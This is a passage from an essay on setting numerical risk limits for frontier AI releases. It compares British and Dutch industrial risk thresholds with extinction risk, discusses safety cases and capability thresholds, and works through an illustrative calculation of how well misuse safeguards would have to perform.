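On this scale, most people's exposure to an AI launch resembles flood risk. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year would be 1,000 times the limit for flood risk. Yet Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year.

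Both figures can be reasonable because they measure different things. Jones calculates the level of risk that would cancel out the benefits. The Dutch limits apply to the risk that remains after society has paid for dikes and safety valves. A passenger might think flying is worth a far higher risk than airlines now impose and still object strongly if an airline skipped maintenance. So a developer that shows launching is better than not launching has not shown that the risk is acceptable.

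The Dutch method assumes that accident rates reflect what society has decided to accept, but some may instead reflect people's ignorance of the risks or their lack of power to object. It also takes little account of how large the benefits are.

### The dispute over numerical limits

The usual objection to a numerical risk limit for AI is that nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to enforce it. HSE told its inspectors to treat risk calculations as an indication rather than an absolute value, even though chemical engineers have records of leaking valves and burst tanks. AI developers have much less evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it says these documents probably can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation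 or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

Extending the old limits to extinction also gives absurd results. With 8 billion deaths, the British line would allow one catastrophe in 800 billion years. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month is about a hundred billion times higher. No test could show that a system met such a limit, so a company ordered to prove it would have to either invent the evidence or stop work.

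Defenders of numerical limits can reply that capability thresholds also imply probabilities, but unstated ones. Suppose 100 people a year would try to use a model for an attack that kills 100 others, and each would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of success if the model had no safeguards. That is 0.1 successful attacks a year. The safeguards must stop 99.9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to meet the British limit of one in 10,000 years, and all but one in a million to meet the Dutch limit. A company that considers its safeguards sufficient at 99% has accepted a rate of one such attack every 1,000 years, whether or not it has calculated that rate.

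The inputs in this example are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If 1,000 people would try instead of 100, the safeguards would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. If one trick defeated the safeguards for every attacker, the safeguards' average success rate would be a poor guide to the risk. But writing the calculation down shows which input matters most and lets outside assessors dispute it.

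Uncertainty also matters less when an estimate is far from the limit. If experts put a risk between 0.1% and 3%, and the limit is one in a million, even their lowest estimate is 1,000 times the limit, so they don't need to agree on a more precise figure before refusing. False precision is a serious danger mainly when the estimate is close to the limit.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which developers would first state the probability and severity of harm they are prepared to accept, then use those figures to help set capability thresholds. Decisions about particular models would rely mainly on the thresholds. This seems the best arrangement for now, because it keeps weak estimates out of the final decision on each release but still makes developers say how much risk they think other people should bear. Governments would have to approve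 the figures, though, because otherwise the companies that profit from a launch would also choose how much risk is acceptable.
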